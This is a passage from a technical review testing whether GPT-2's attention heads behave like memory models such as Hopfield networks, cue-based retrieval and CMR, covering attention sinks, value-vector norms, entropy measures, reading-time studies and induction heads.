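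Adding a start token moves the sink but doesn't remove its weight, so a researcher still has to decide whether to renormalize. The most informative choice is to report both the weight on the sink and the renormalized weights on the other tokens. This preserves all the information in the original weights and separates whether a head retrieves from what it retrieves.

Any of these methods may leave sinks among the remaining tokens. Gu and colleagues cite work that found sinks on full stops and line breaks in some models. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a built-in learned sink absorbed most of the idle attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. It is therefore worth checking for any token that gets a large weight from nearly every query before fitting a memory model to the rest.

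### The length of value vectors

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. For GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, Bricken and Pehlevan each time plotted 500,000 randomly chosen points, each pairing a token's attention weight with the length of its weighted value vector. They found that tokens with little weight can have very long value vectors. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

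The plot shows that some tokens have low weights and long value vectors, but not that the two are correlated. In a 700-token text, the average weight is about 0.003 (own arithmetic), so almost any random sample of points will have mostly low weights. The longest vectors would probably have low weights even if length and weight were unrelated. The comparison with a vector of length 1 also needs care, because if every value vector in a head had a length of 20, the token with a weight of 0.1 would still contribute a tenth of the total, as its weight suggests.

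Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had already developed a method for this problem, which they call norm-based analysis. They multiply each value vector by the head's part of the output matrix, which gives the vector that the token would add to the layer's output at full weight:

f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

They then multiply f(x) by the attention weight and use the length of the result as the token's contribution.

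Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT places a separator token, written [SEP], after each part of its input, and many heads give it very large weights. Earlier researchers had suggested that this is how a head does nothing. Norm-based analysis supports this explanation, because the separator's contribution was small. Its vector was usually short where its weight was large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

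Kobayashi and colleagues and Bricken and Pehlevan agree that attention weight alone is a poor measure of what a head passes on. In BERT, weights exaggerate the contribution of a few special tokens, while in GPT-2, Bricken and Pehlevan worry that weights understate the contribution of tokens with long value vectors. Both errors could have the same source if GPT-2's first token has a short value vector, as Gu and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B. That token would take most of the weight and leave little for the other tokens, whose vectors are longer. The near-zero correlation for ordinary tokens in BERT suggests that the pattern in GPT-2 might largely disappear without the first token. Redrawing the scatter plot without that token would be a simple check.

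Another advantage of Kobayashi and colleagues' measure for GPT-2 is that f(x) stays the same if one multiplies a head's values by an invertible matrix and undoes the change in the output matrix. This operation, which has a counterpart for queries and keys, does change the lengths of the value vectors in Bricken and Pehlevan's plot. However, f(x) still depends on the value bias, which some versions of TransformerLens move into the layer's output bias, so studies that compare contributions should treat this bias in the same way. Long contributions can also cancel out if they point in opposite directions, so their lengths alone do not determine their combined effect.

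In the original SDM, every stored 1 or 0 moves a counter by the same amount, so a pattern's influence depends only on its weight. Bricken and Pehlevan therefore say that SDM predicts normalized values as well as normalized queries and keys.

Two GPT-2 models were trained on a collection of text, one of which scaled every value vector to length 1 before adding them up. The two models performed almost identically in training. In this experiment, then, GPT-2's architecture did not need differences in value length, and the normalized model's attention weights are easier to interpret. Because normalization did not improve performance, the result is not evidence for SDM over other theories. It also doesn't make the released GPT-2 easier to interpret, because OpenAI trained that model without this constraint.

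In the normalized model, all value vectors have length 1, so a head can't keep its output small by attending to a short one. It could still attend to a token with a constant value and have the layer's output bias cancel the result, or spread its attention so that the values cancel each other. Bricken and Pehlevan do not report how much weight the first token received in this model. If a sink remained at full strength, it would show that GPT-2 can form one without short value vectors.

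### Whether attention weights explain the output

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they often do not. In text classifiers, they found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A trained model might never produce such weights, so their existence doesn't make the model's actual weights meaningless.

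Both papers studied classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design, but the dispute affects what a memory model can show about GPT-2. To test only whether a head's weights follow a certain function of its queries and keys, it is enough to measure the weights, even if they don't explain the output. It is a stronger claim that the head retrieves information GPT-2 uses. Moving weight between two tokens with very short value vectors would hardly change a head's output, so predicting those weights accurately would be little evidence of what the head does. Supporting the stronger claim requires measuring contributions, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, and showing that GPT-2's predictions get worse when the head is switched off.

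## How widely a head spreads its attention: modern Hopfield networks and cue-based retrieval

The spread of a head's attention is the number of tokens that share most of its weight. In a modern Hopfield network, a type of associative memory, spread indicates whether the network has returned one stored pattern or an average of several. In cue-based retrieval, a psychological theory of how people understand sentences, a wide spread suggests that similar words are competing. Spread depends only on attention weights, so it is the same in all equivalent checkpoints.

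### The energy of a modern Hopfield network

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, assigns a number called the energy to every state it can be in. Stored patterns lie at low points of the energy, so a network that starts near a pattern and keeps lowering its energy ends up at that pattern. The original network works with bits and stores few patterns, about 0.138 per bit if small errors are acceptable, or about 9 for 64 bits (own arithmetic). Later versions use steeper energy functions and store many more.

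Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended one of these later versions to continuous vectors. In the notation for attention, the state is the query q and the stored patterns are the keys k₁ to k_N. The energy is

E(q) = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β kᵢ·q) + ½ q·q + constant

The first term falls as q's dot product with a key grows. The second term rises with the length of q, which keeps q from growing without limit. The constant depends on the keys but not on q.

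Setting the slope of the energy to zero gives q = K softmax(βKᵀq), so the energy is flat only where the query equals its own weighted average of the keys. The update rule replaces the query with that average:

new q = K softmax(βKᵀq)

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates make the energy converge to its value at one of these flat points. The update rule is the attention formula with keys in place of values. To get the full attention formula, they multiply the result by another matrix, which turns the average of the keys into an average of values.

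They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors, but the guaranteed number can still be small. In their two worked examples, the proof guarantees about 7 patterns for vectors of 20 entries and about 11 for vectors of 75 (own arithmetic).

### One pattern, a cluster or everything

The separation of the keys determines where repeated updates end. A key's separation is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other key. If this difference is large compared with 1/β, a query that starts near the key settles very close to it, usually after a single update. If a few keys are close together but far from the rest, the query settles near their average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. If no key stands out, the query settles near the average of all the keys.

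Suppose a memory holds three keys of length 1: A = (0.96, 0.28), B = (0.96, −0.28) and C = (−1, 0). A and B are similar, and C points the other way. The table follows a query that starts at A (own arithmetic). Its third column gives k, the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to at least 0.90.

| β | Weights on A, B and C at the first update | k | Where repeated updates end |
|---|---|---|---|
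| 50 | 0.9996, 0.0004, 0.0000 | 1 | (0.96, 0.28), which is A |
| 4 | 0.65, 0.35, 0.00 | 2 | (0.96, 0), the average of A and B |
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | 3 | (0.33, 0), close to the average of all three |

When β is 4, the memory can't separate A from B, even if the query is an exact copy of A. A and B become separate resting points only when β exceeds about 12.8.

In this example, k matches all three outcomes, but it doesn't always. Suppose β is still 4 and the query is five times as long as A, at (4.8, 1.4). The first update gives A 96% of the weight, so k is 1. The resulting query is only about as long as a key, so the second update gives A 64%, and further updates end at the average of A and B. GPT-2 applies each head once per token, so k measured in GPT-2 reflects only the first update. It can therefore suggest that a head retrieves one pattern when repeated updates would settle on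 a cluster.

### The spread of attention in BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues measured k in pretrained BERT models, including one with 12 layers that reads up to 512 tokens. For each head, they calculated k on many sequences and took the median. They then sorted the heads into four classes by comparing the median with the number of tokens, N.

| Class | Median k | Median k for 512 tokens | Interpretation | Where it is common |
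|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | More than N/2 | More than 256 | Average over a very large number of tokens | First layers |
| II | More than N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Large metastable state | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | More than N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state | Last layers |
| IV | Up to N/32 | Up to 16 | Small metastable state or a single pattern | Layers 6 to 8 |

They suggest that the class III heads in the last layers collect the information BERT needs for its task, but the measurement of k doesn't test this hypothesis.

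The four classes fit the theory's three outcomes poorly. A head that always retrieves one token and a head that averages 16 tokens both belong to class IV, so the classification doesn't distinguish retrieval from averaging over a small cluster. The distribution of k for each head is more informative, and Ramsauer and colleagues plot it.

They also trained a smaller BERT to see when the classes appear. Heads in the middle layers often changed to class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 of the 1.45 million training steps, at the same time as a large drop in prediction loss. Heads in this class hardly changed after that. The timing suggests that sharp attention helps the model, but Ramsauer and colleagues say the change could also be an artefact, perhaps a harmful one.

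If early heads only average, they should not need queries and keys. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore designed a replacement, in which each position in the text has a bell-shaped curve of weights with a learned centre and width. The weights depend on position, not content. For 512 tokens, such a head has 1,024 parameters for its weights, compared with 98,304 in the query and key matrices of a standard BERT head (own arithmetic). If a model did equally well with these heads, its original heads would not need to search by content. This would not show that they average, because a narrow curve can also pick out a single position, such as the previous token.

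The class limits need adjusting for GPT-2. In BERT, every token can attend to the whole text, but GPT-2's causal mask limits the token at position 20 to 20 tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens, any query in the first 32 positions has a k of at most 32 and therefore falls in class IV, even if it spreads its attention evenly. Dividing k by the number of visible tokens solves this, although the first few positions still provide little information.

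### Concentrated attention without a retrieved memory

A small k shows that a head's attention is concentrated, but a head can concentrate on an attention sink. Suppose that at the 700th token of a text, a head puts 0.92 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly. Then k is 1, as in a sharp retrieval. If the researcher leaves out the first token, the remaining weights are even, so k rises to 630 (own arithmetic) and the head moves from the narrowest class to the widest.

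The effect is also abrupt. If the first token receives 0.57 of the attention, the average that Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small, and the rest is spread evenly over the other tokens, k is 538 (my calculation). k falls to 1 once the first token's weight reaches 0.90. A small change in the strength of a sink can therefore look like a change from averaging to retrieval.

BERT has the same problem with its separator tokens, which get large attention weights but contribute little, so some class IV heads in its middle layers may have little effect. A similar doubt applies to the sharp middle layers in GPT-2's effective β profile, so the resemblance between the two models doesn't show that both retrieve single memories there. Repeating the BERT analysis with Kobayashi and colleagues' measure of each token's contribution, instead of the attention weights, would show how many heads remain in class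 IV.

Even a head that concentrates on an ordinary token may have chosen the wrong one. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Hopfield Network*, criticize the usual standard for successful retrieval, which is that the output lies close to some stored pattern. They define correct retrieval as returning the pattern that most probably gave rise to the query, which depends on the context. For example, "click" is close to "tap" in meaning, to "clique" in sound and to "clock" in spelling, so no fixed measure of similarity can be right for all three. They propose a Hopfield network that learns its measure of similarity from examples.

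A transformer also learns what counts as similar, through its query and key matrices, so this criticism applies more to Hopfield networks with fixed similarity than to attention. But it does apply to k, which contains no information about which token is correct.

### What a Hopfield memory requires besides spread

Ramsauer and colleagues' formula applies to any attention head, because they let separate matrices produce the queries and keys before retrieval begins. Testing a trained model therefore can't disprove it. The stronger claim that a head works as a Hopfield memory has further conditions, which GPT-2 only partly meets.

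One condition is that the output lies in the same space as the keys. In the Hopfield version, each value is the key multiplied by a matrix, so two tokens with the same key have the same value. In GPT-2, the value comes directly from the token's full vector, so two tokens can share a key but have different values, and a head can return information that its keys do not contain.

In a modern Hopfield network, the output should also be able to serve as the next query, but GPT-2's next layer makes a new query with different matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that one update is usually enough, but their proof covers well-separated patterns, not the heads that they interpret as averaging over a cluster.

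Like the cosines in SDM, the energy depends on the coordinates of the queries and keys. A change of coordinates leaves the first update's weights unchanged, but it changes the dot products between keys, which control all later updates. In the two equivalent versions of the earlier three-token example, the separation of the second key is 9 with the original keys and 3 with the new ones (own arithmetic). Ramsauer and colleagues' guarantees of accurate retrieval depend on this separation, so a researcher can't check them on GPT-2 without first choosing coordinates.

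### Symmetry between queries and keys

In a memory that retrieves by similarity, token *a* should be as similar to token *b* as *b* is to *a*. For attention, this means the matrix W_QK, which combines the query and key matrices, is symmetric. The Hopfield update rule doesn't strictly require this, because its stored patterns stay fixed and only the query changes. But without symmetry, it is hard to argue that a token's vector retrieves others like it.

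Symmetry is not sufficient either. If W_QK were the negative identity matrix, it would be symmetric, but each token would attend most to the tokens that resembled it least.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured symmetry in a large set of pretrained models. They split W_QK into a symmetric part S, which equals its own transpose, and a skew-symmetric part T, which equals minus its own transpose. Writing ‖S‖² for the sum of the squared entries of S, the score is

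symmetry = (‖S‖² − ‖T‖²) / ‖W_QK‖²

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) has ‖S‖² = 4 and ‖T‖² = 2, so its score is 2/6, or 0.33 (own arithmetic). Saponati and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of 2, which conflicts with their stated range of −1 to 1. If their calculations include that factor, all the scores below should be half as large, but the models' order would not change.

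They also calculated a directionality score, which is negative when W_QK has a few unusually large columns and positive when it has a few unusually large rows. A large column means that one entry of the attended token's vector strongly affects the attention score. The table gives medians across layers.

| Model | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| BERT-large | 0.44 | −0.03 |
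| ModernBERT-base | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The training task explains much of the difference in symmetry between BERT and GPT-2. Each time one token helps to predict another, training adds a small matrix to W_QK, formed from the products of the entries of the two tokens' vectors. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so a pair of tokens can contribute in both orders, and the sum of the two contributions is roughly symmetric. GPT-2 uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones, so each pair contributes in one order. Saponati and colleagues tested this by training 12-layer models both ways, and symmetry was higher with bidirectional training on all three datasets. However, ModernBERT's score is close to GPT-2's, so bidirectional training doesn't guarantee high symmetry.

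GPT-2 small's score of 0.15 means that the symmetric part makes up about 58% of the squared size of W_QK, compared with 76% in BERT-base and 50% for a random matrix (own arithmetic). GPT-2 is therefore much closer to no symmetry than to full symmetry. Ramsauer and colleagues tested their theory on BERT, which comes closer to comparing tokens by resemblance, so their conclusions may not carry over to GPT-2 even if its values of k are similar.

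Changing the coordinates of queries and keys doesn't affect these scores, because W_QK stays the same. Folding LayerNorm's learned scale into the matrices changes the scores, so studies being compared should handle it the same way. Each score describes a whole layer, whose matrix is the sum of its heads' matrices. Two heads with opposite asymmetries could therefore add up to a symmetric layer, and a few strongly asymmetric heads could hide a symmetric head. Testing individual heads as Hopfield memories would require a score for each head.

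GPT-2 small's strongly negative directionality may partly reflect its attention sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that three entries of the first token's vector carry the signal that attracts attention, and large columns for those three entries would make directionality strongly negative. Checking which columns are large would show whether this explanation is right.

### Interference between similar words

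Cue-based retrieval is a theory of the effort it takes to understand a sentence. A reader who reaches a verb must connect it to its subject, which may be many words back. According to the theory, the verb supplies cues, such as "subject" or "plural", and the reader's memory compares them with all the stored words at once. If several words match, they interfere with one another, and retrieval becomes slower or less accurate.

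*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment that Van Dyke published in 2002. Her sentences describe a resident who "was complaining". The words between the resident and that verb are "who was living near the dangerous warehouse" in one version and "who said that the warehouse was dangerous" in the other. In the second version, the warehouse is a subject too, and people read "was complaining" more slowly than in the first.

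Interference can also speed up reading. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, discuss the ungrammatical sentences "The key to the cabinet are on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People read "are" faster in the version with "cabinets". One explanation is that they sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake, because it matches the plural verb, and so miss the error that slows them down in the other version. Competition between words therefore doesn't always predict slower reading, and any measure of competition in GPT-2 also needs a rule for converting it into reading time.

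In 2021, Ryu and Lewis proposed that self-attention works like this kind of retrieval. In Timkey and Linzen's explanation of the proposal, the query corresponds to the verb's cues, the keys to the features of the words in memory, and the attention score to the strength of the match. Ryu and Lewis measured interference by the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when one word has nearly all the weight and high when many words share it. A head in GPT-2 that usually attends from a verb to its subject showed patterns consistent with interference. The result depended on finding that specialized head. Oh and Schuler (2022) report in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* that a later version that combined heads did not predict reading times well once the researchers accounted for how predictable each word was.

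### Normalized attention entropy

Oh and Schuler changed the measure so that it could be used on ordinary texts. A token late in a text can attend to more words than an early one, which raises its largest possible entropy. They therefore leave out the current token, rescale the weights on the earlier tokens to add up to 1, and divide the entropy by its maximum. With pⱼ for the rescaled weight on token j, the normalized attention entropy of token i is

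entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂(i − 1), summed over the i − 1 earlier tokens

Suppose the fifth token of a text gives weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four earlier tokens and 0.2 to itself. The rescaled weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 1.75 bits and the maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, so the normalized entropy is 0.875. It would be 1 if the four weights were equal and 0 if one token had all the weight.

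Entropy can distinguish attention patterns that have the same k. Weights of 0.89 and 0.11 give a k of 2, as do weights of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, but their entropies are 0.50 and 1.32 bits (own arithmetic). Entropy also changes smoothly with the weights, whereas k changes by whole tokens.

A sink distorts both measures. If 0.92 of the 700th token's attention weight is on the first token and the rest is spread evenly, the normalized entropy is 0.12, which looks like retrieval with almost no interference. Without the first token, it is 1 (own arithmetic). Oh and Schuler reduce this problem by also calculating entropy from contributions instead of weights, using Kobayashi and colleagues' method and rescaling the contributions to add up to 1.

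### Predicting reading times from GPT-2

Oh and Schuler used two collections of reading times to test whether the entropy of GPT-2's attention predicts how long people spend on each word. In the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read 10 English stories at their own pace, one word at a time. In the Dundee Corpus, 10 people read 67 newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes. After filtering, Natural Stories had 770,102 observations and Dundee had 195,507.

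They ran the same texts through GPT-2 small and measured attention only in the last layer, since its output leads directly to the model's prediction. They then combined the values of that layer's 12 heads. The choice of layer was fortunate because attention sinks are weaker there than in the middle layers, but it leaves out 132 of the model's 144 heads.

Besides entropy, they tested measures of how much attention shifts from one token to the next. The most successful was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in weight over all tokens. They computed it from a version of the contributions that also accounts for the steps after attention, where its output is added to the token's vector and LayerNorm is applied.

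The main comparison was with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 assigns to a word. Surprisal already predicts reading times well, so a memory measure is useful only if it improves on its predictions. Oh and Schuler's regressions also included word length, word frequency and position, among other variables. They fitted the regressions on half of the observations, used a quarter to choose the best measures, and kept the last quarter for a final test. The table gives the predicted increase in reading time when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

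| Reading times | Attention measure | Effect of the attention measure | Effect of surprisal in the same regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Natural Stories | Manhattan distance | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Dundee | Entropy | Not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee | Manhattan distance | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

Entropy has a large effect in the Natural Stories data, and the test on held-out observations makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. On the Dundee data, the regression gave entropy an effect with the wrong sign. Oh and Schuler suspect that the fitting had not converged properly and count the result as not significant. The evidence for entropy therefore comes from only one of the two collections, though the Dundee result doesn't contradict it.

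The two attention measures are strongly correlated, at about 0.9. On the Natural Stories data, adding entropy to a regression that already contained the Manhattan distance improved the prediction, but adding the distance to one that already contained entropy did not (p = 0.236). Entropy therefore seems to account for what the distance predicts in this dataset.

Oh and Schuler add up the values for a word's tokens when GPT-2 splits it into several, which could inflate the effects. A word with two tokens gets roughly twice the entropy of a word with one, even if its attention is no more diffuse. GPT-2 tends to split rare and long words, which people also read slowly. The regressions include word length and frequency, but Oh and Schuler do not list the number of tokens among the controls. Summing could also help explain why entropy and distance are so closely correlated. Averaging over a word's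 tokens, or testing only words with a single token, would show how much of the effect depends on summing.

### Words or phrases in memory

The theory doesn't specify whether a reader's memory holds separate words or holds phrases that the reader has already put together. Yoshida and colleagues compared these possibilities with two models of their own instead of GPT-2. Each had 252 million parameters, and both learned from the same 1.8 million sentences of newspaper text.

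One model was a standard transformer that attends to earlier tokens. The other was a Transformer Grammar, which generates the grammatical structure of a sentence along with its words. When a phrase such as "the blue bird" is complete, this model combines it into a single vector. Later tokens can attend to that vector but no longer to the phrase's separate words.

Yoshida and colleagues used normalized attention entropy from both models to predict the Natural Stories reading times. They again calculated it from contributions in the top layer. They trained each model three times from different random starting points. Their regressions included surprisal from both models and the number of items that the Transformer Grammar held in memory at each word. The log-likelihood gain in the table measures how much adding the entropy improves a regression's fit, and the ± values are standard deviations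 across the three training runs.

| Model | Log-likelihood gain | Effect at the current word | Effect at the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammar | 96.3 ± 3.0 | 2.91 ms | 0.66 ms |
| Standard transformer | 35.2 ± 7.0 | 1.77 ms | 0.29 ms |

The effect at the next word was significant in all three runs for the Transformer Grammar but in only one for the standard transformer. A regression with both entropies fitted better than one with either alone. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people use two kinds of memory, one based on grammatical structure and one based on the sequence of words, and that attention can serve as the retrieval mechanism for both.

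The Transformer Grammar had an advantage because Yoshida and colleagues gave it the correct structure of every sentence. A reader has to work out the structure while reading and can get it wrong at first. The researchers got similar results when they used several possible structures from an automatic parser, so the advantage probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The effects are small compared with the average reading time of 335 ms. They are also smaller than Oh and Schuler's 6.87 ms, but the two studies used different models, control variables and regression methods, so their effects can't be compared directly. The result for the standard transformer shows that entropy from a model other than GPT-2 can predict these reading times.

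### A model with one attention head

Timkey and Linzen object to using GPT-2 as a model of a reader's memory. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so if each head retrieves something, the model makes 144 retrievals per token. Cue-based theories allow only one or two per word, because people can keep very few items in mind at once.

It is also unclear how to combine the heads into one measure. One head might find a verb's subject by its grammatical number and another by its meaning, so each would show a different kind of interference. Adding their entropies can miss competition altogether. If one head puts all its weight on "key" and another on "cabinets", each has an entropy of zero, although the model as a whole has retrieved two rival subjects.

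Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head. The network reads one word at a time and passes a summary of the text forward. The head attends only to earlier words, since the current word is available without retrieval. They trained 15 versions on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Ten of these also learned to predict each word's grammatical category, to encourage the model to use syntax.

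They checked the head on about 17,000 subject-verb pairs. At the verb, the subject received the largest weight more often than chance, although training never marked the subject as the right word. They then compared the model with human judgements and reading behaviour on sentences with competing nouns, and report that its one head reproduces interference from both grammar and meaning. In an example of interference from meaning, readers find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than the same sentence with "handle" instead of "knife".

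This design is closer to the psychological theory than GPT-2 is, and it removes the need to search for a suitable head. It shows that attention can reproduce the interference seen in people when a model has to rely on a single retrieval, but not that any particular GPT-2 head works this way.

### What a fit to human reading supports

Oh and Schuler take their results as support for the view that self-attention carries out cue-based retrieval. Their regressions show that GPT-2's attention contains information about reading difficulty beyond each word's surprisal. This constrains theories of reading, because GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, not on reading times.

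A correlation between attention entropy and reading times is weaker evidence about the mechanism inside GPT-2. Entropy does not depend on which words received the weight, so a head could predict slow reading without attending to the right subject. Oh and Schuler also found that the Manhattan distance is larger at the last noun of a subject, averaging about 19 compared with 17 for other nouns. Readers may slow down at such boundaries for reasons other than retrieval, and GPT-2's attention may shift there because the likely next words change. Reading times and attention shifts could then be correlated without a shared memory process.

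Yoshida and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, because two models with different memory contents both predicted reading times. A good prediction from GPT-2 therefore wouldn't establish that its memory resembles a reader's. Cue-based retrieval also implies only that more diffuse attention should usually go with slower reading, not that a given sentence should have any particular entropy. SDM at least gives numerical reference values for β.

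The same spread also means different things in the two theories. If two earlier words each get half of a head's weight, a Hopfield network may have settled on the average of a cluster, which is one of its normal outcomes. In cue-based retrieval, the same weights indicate competition and possible error. Entropy and k can't distinguish these interpretations, but the theories differ on which words should share the weight. The words in a Hopfield cluster have keys that are close to each other, while competing words only need to match the same query. They can match it for different reasons. For example, "key" may match the cue for a subject while "cabinets" matches the cue for a plural.

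Pairs of sentences that differ in one feature can test the cue-based interpretation. If a head retrieves the subject by its cues, changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" before the verb "are" should move weight from that noun to "key". The weights should hardly change in a head that averages over nearly every token, even if both heads started with high entropy.

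## The distance between a head's attention and a predicted pattern: the episodic-memory test

Entropy and k measure how widely a head spreads its weight, but not which tokens receive it. A stricter test is to predict the weight on every token and measure how far the head's attention is from that prediction.

"Distance" has two meanings here. In SDM, it is the number of bits that differ between a query and its target, and the critical distance is a limit on that number. The second distance is the difference between measured and predicted attention weights. One distance can be small while the other is large. For example, a query can match its target exactly, at a distance of zero bits, in a head whose β is so low that it spreads its attention almost evenly. If the theory predicted a sharp peak on the target, the second distance is large.

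### A text with a known target

In ordinary text, it is rarely clear which earlier token a head should retrieve. Suppose an article mentions New York five times. When "New" appears again, a head could attend to any earlier "York", but GPT-2 can also predict "York" without attending to any of them, because it learned the phrase in training. Other heads may retrieve something else, such as the subject of the sentence.

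Li and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by repeating a list of 100 random tokens, so that the next token in the second pass can be predicted only from the first. With a start token in front, the text has 201 tokens. They describe each token of the first pass by its lag, which is its position relative to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Lag 0 is that occurrence, lag +1 is the token after it and lag −1 is the token before it. A head that attends to duplicates of the current token therefore has its target at lag 0, and a head that attends to the token that came next has its target at lag +1.

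The successor is always exactly 99 tokens back, so a head that attended 99 tokens back regardless of content would look like a perfect memory. Using lists of different lengths would rule this out. The text is also unlike anything GPT-2 saw in training. Li and colleagues chose it partly to keep ordinary word statistics out of the measurement, so they have to check separately whether the same heads matter in normal text.

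### Four measures of disagreement

Let m be the measured weight on each of N tokens and p the predicted weight. Four common measures compare the two:

- Mean squared error is the average of (m − p)² over the tokens.
- Total variation is half the sum of |m − p|, which equals the amount of weight on the wrong tokens.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum of m × ln(m/p). It is large when a token gets much more weight than predicted, relative to a small prediction.
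- Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one set of weights into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved times the number of positions it moves.

Suppose a theory predicts weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for three neighbouring tokens, but a head's weight on the first token is 0.2 lower than predicted. The table shows the result if that 0.2 moves to the second token or to the third (own arithmetic).

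| Measured weights | Mean squared error | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.027 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.4 |

Only the earth mover's distance depends on how far the weight moved. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also differs between the rows, but that is because the theory predicts little weight on the third token.

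The right measure depends on the theory. SDM and Hopfield networks have no order among their stored patterns, so total variation suits them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence as defined above doesn't suit binary SDM, because it would be infinite whenever the head can attend to a token beyond SDM's cut-off. A theory about neighbouring items in a list needs the earth mover's distance, because an error of one position should count for less than an error of 50. However, an attention sink would dominate that distance. If 0.56 of the weight is on the first token and the theory predicts that weight 100 positions later, the sink alone adds 56 to the distance (own arithmetic).

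Mean squared error has the drawback of shrinking as the text gets longer, even when the total mismatch stays the same. If the three tokens are part of a list of 1,000 and all the other weights are as predicted, the error falls from 0.027 to 0.00008, while total variation stays at 0.2 (own arithmetic).

Li and colleagues apply a version of mean squared error to softmax inputs instead of attention weights. The other three measures can't be used on softmax inputs, which can be negative and don't add up to 1.

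### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to output that token next. After "A B C D A B", it attends to C. Li and colleagues use two scores to identify such heads.

The matching score is the share of a head's total attention weight that goes to the tokens an ideal induction head would attend to. Li and colleagues say an ideal head scores 1, but on the repeated list their formula gives at most about 0.5, because the 100 tokens of the first pass have nothing to match (this report's calculation). The lower maximum doesn't change how heads rank.

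The copying score measures whether a head's attention to a token makes GPT-2 more likely to predict that token. Li and colleagues multiply the matrices that lead from a token through the head's values to the final prediction. They then divide the sum of the product's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result lies between −1 and 1, and an induction head should have a positive score.

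Several heads in GPT-2 small have a high matching score, and L5H1 (layer 5, head 1) has the highest. It attends mostly to the start token during the first pass, then mostly to the token that followed the current token in the first pass during the second. The resting-state account of attention sinks predicts this change for a head that retrieves.

An induction head needs help from an earlier layer, because a token's vector doesn't initially contain any information about its neighbours. Earlier research on two-layer transformers found two ways to supply it:

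- In K-composition, an earlier head copies each token's identity into the vector of the token after it. C's key then contains the information "I follow B", and the query of the second B matches it.
- In Q-composition, an earlier head finds the first B and copies its position into the vector of the second B. The query of the second B then asks for the position after that one.

### How CMR works

Contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) is a model of free recall, an experiment in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list (temporal contiguity), and they prefer words that came after it to words that came before it (forward asymmetry). The conditional response probability curve shows both effects. It gives the probability that the next word recalled comes from a given lag, meaning its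 position in the list relative to the last word recalled. In data from 171 participants, the best tenth had a sharper curve than the rest, with a stronger forward preference.

CMR explains these effects with a context vector t, which drifts as the list goes on:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + buᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input from the current word, b is the drift rate, and ρ keeps the length of t at 1. Li and colleagues write the drift rate as β, but it is unrelated to the inverse temperature. A drift rate of 1 replaces the context at every word, while a low drift rate keeps much of the earlier context.

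During study, the input uᵢ is the word's vector fᵢ, which has a single 1 in a position reserved for that word. The model links each word with the context just before it, tᵢ₋₁, so that each can retrieve the other.

During recall, suppose the model has just produced the word from position j. That word supplies a mixture of two inputs:

u = (1 − γ)fⱼ + γtⱼ₋₁

The first part is the word's own vector, and the second is the context in which the model studied the word. The model updates its context with this input, using a separate drift rate for recall. It then measures each word's match as the dot product of the new context and that word's stored context. The best match is the most likely next word.

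With a study drift rate of 0.6, ρ is 0.8. The table gives the match between u and the stored contexts of words near position j, excluding what remains of the older context (own arithmetic).

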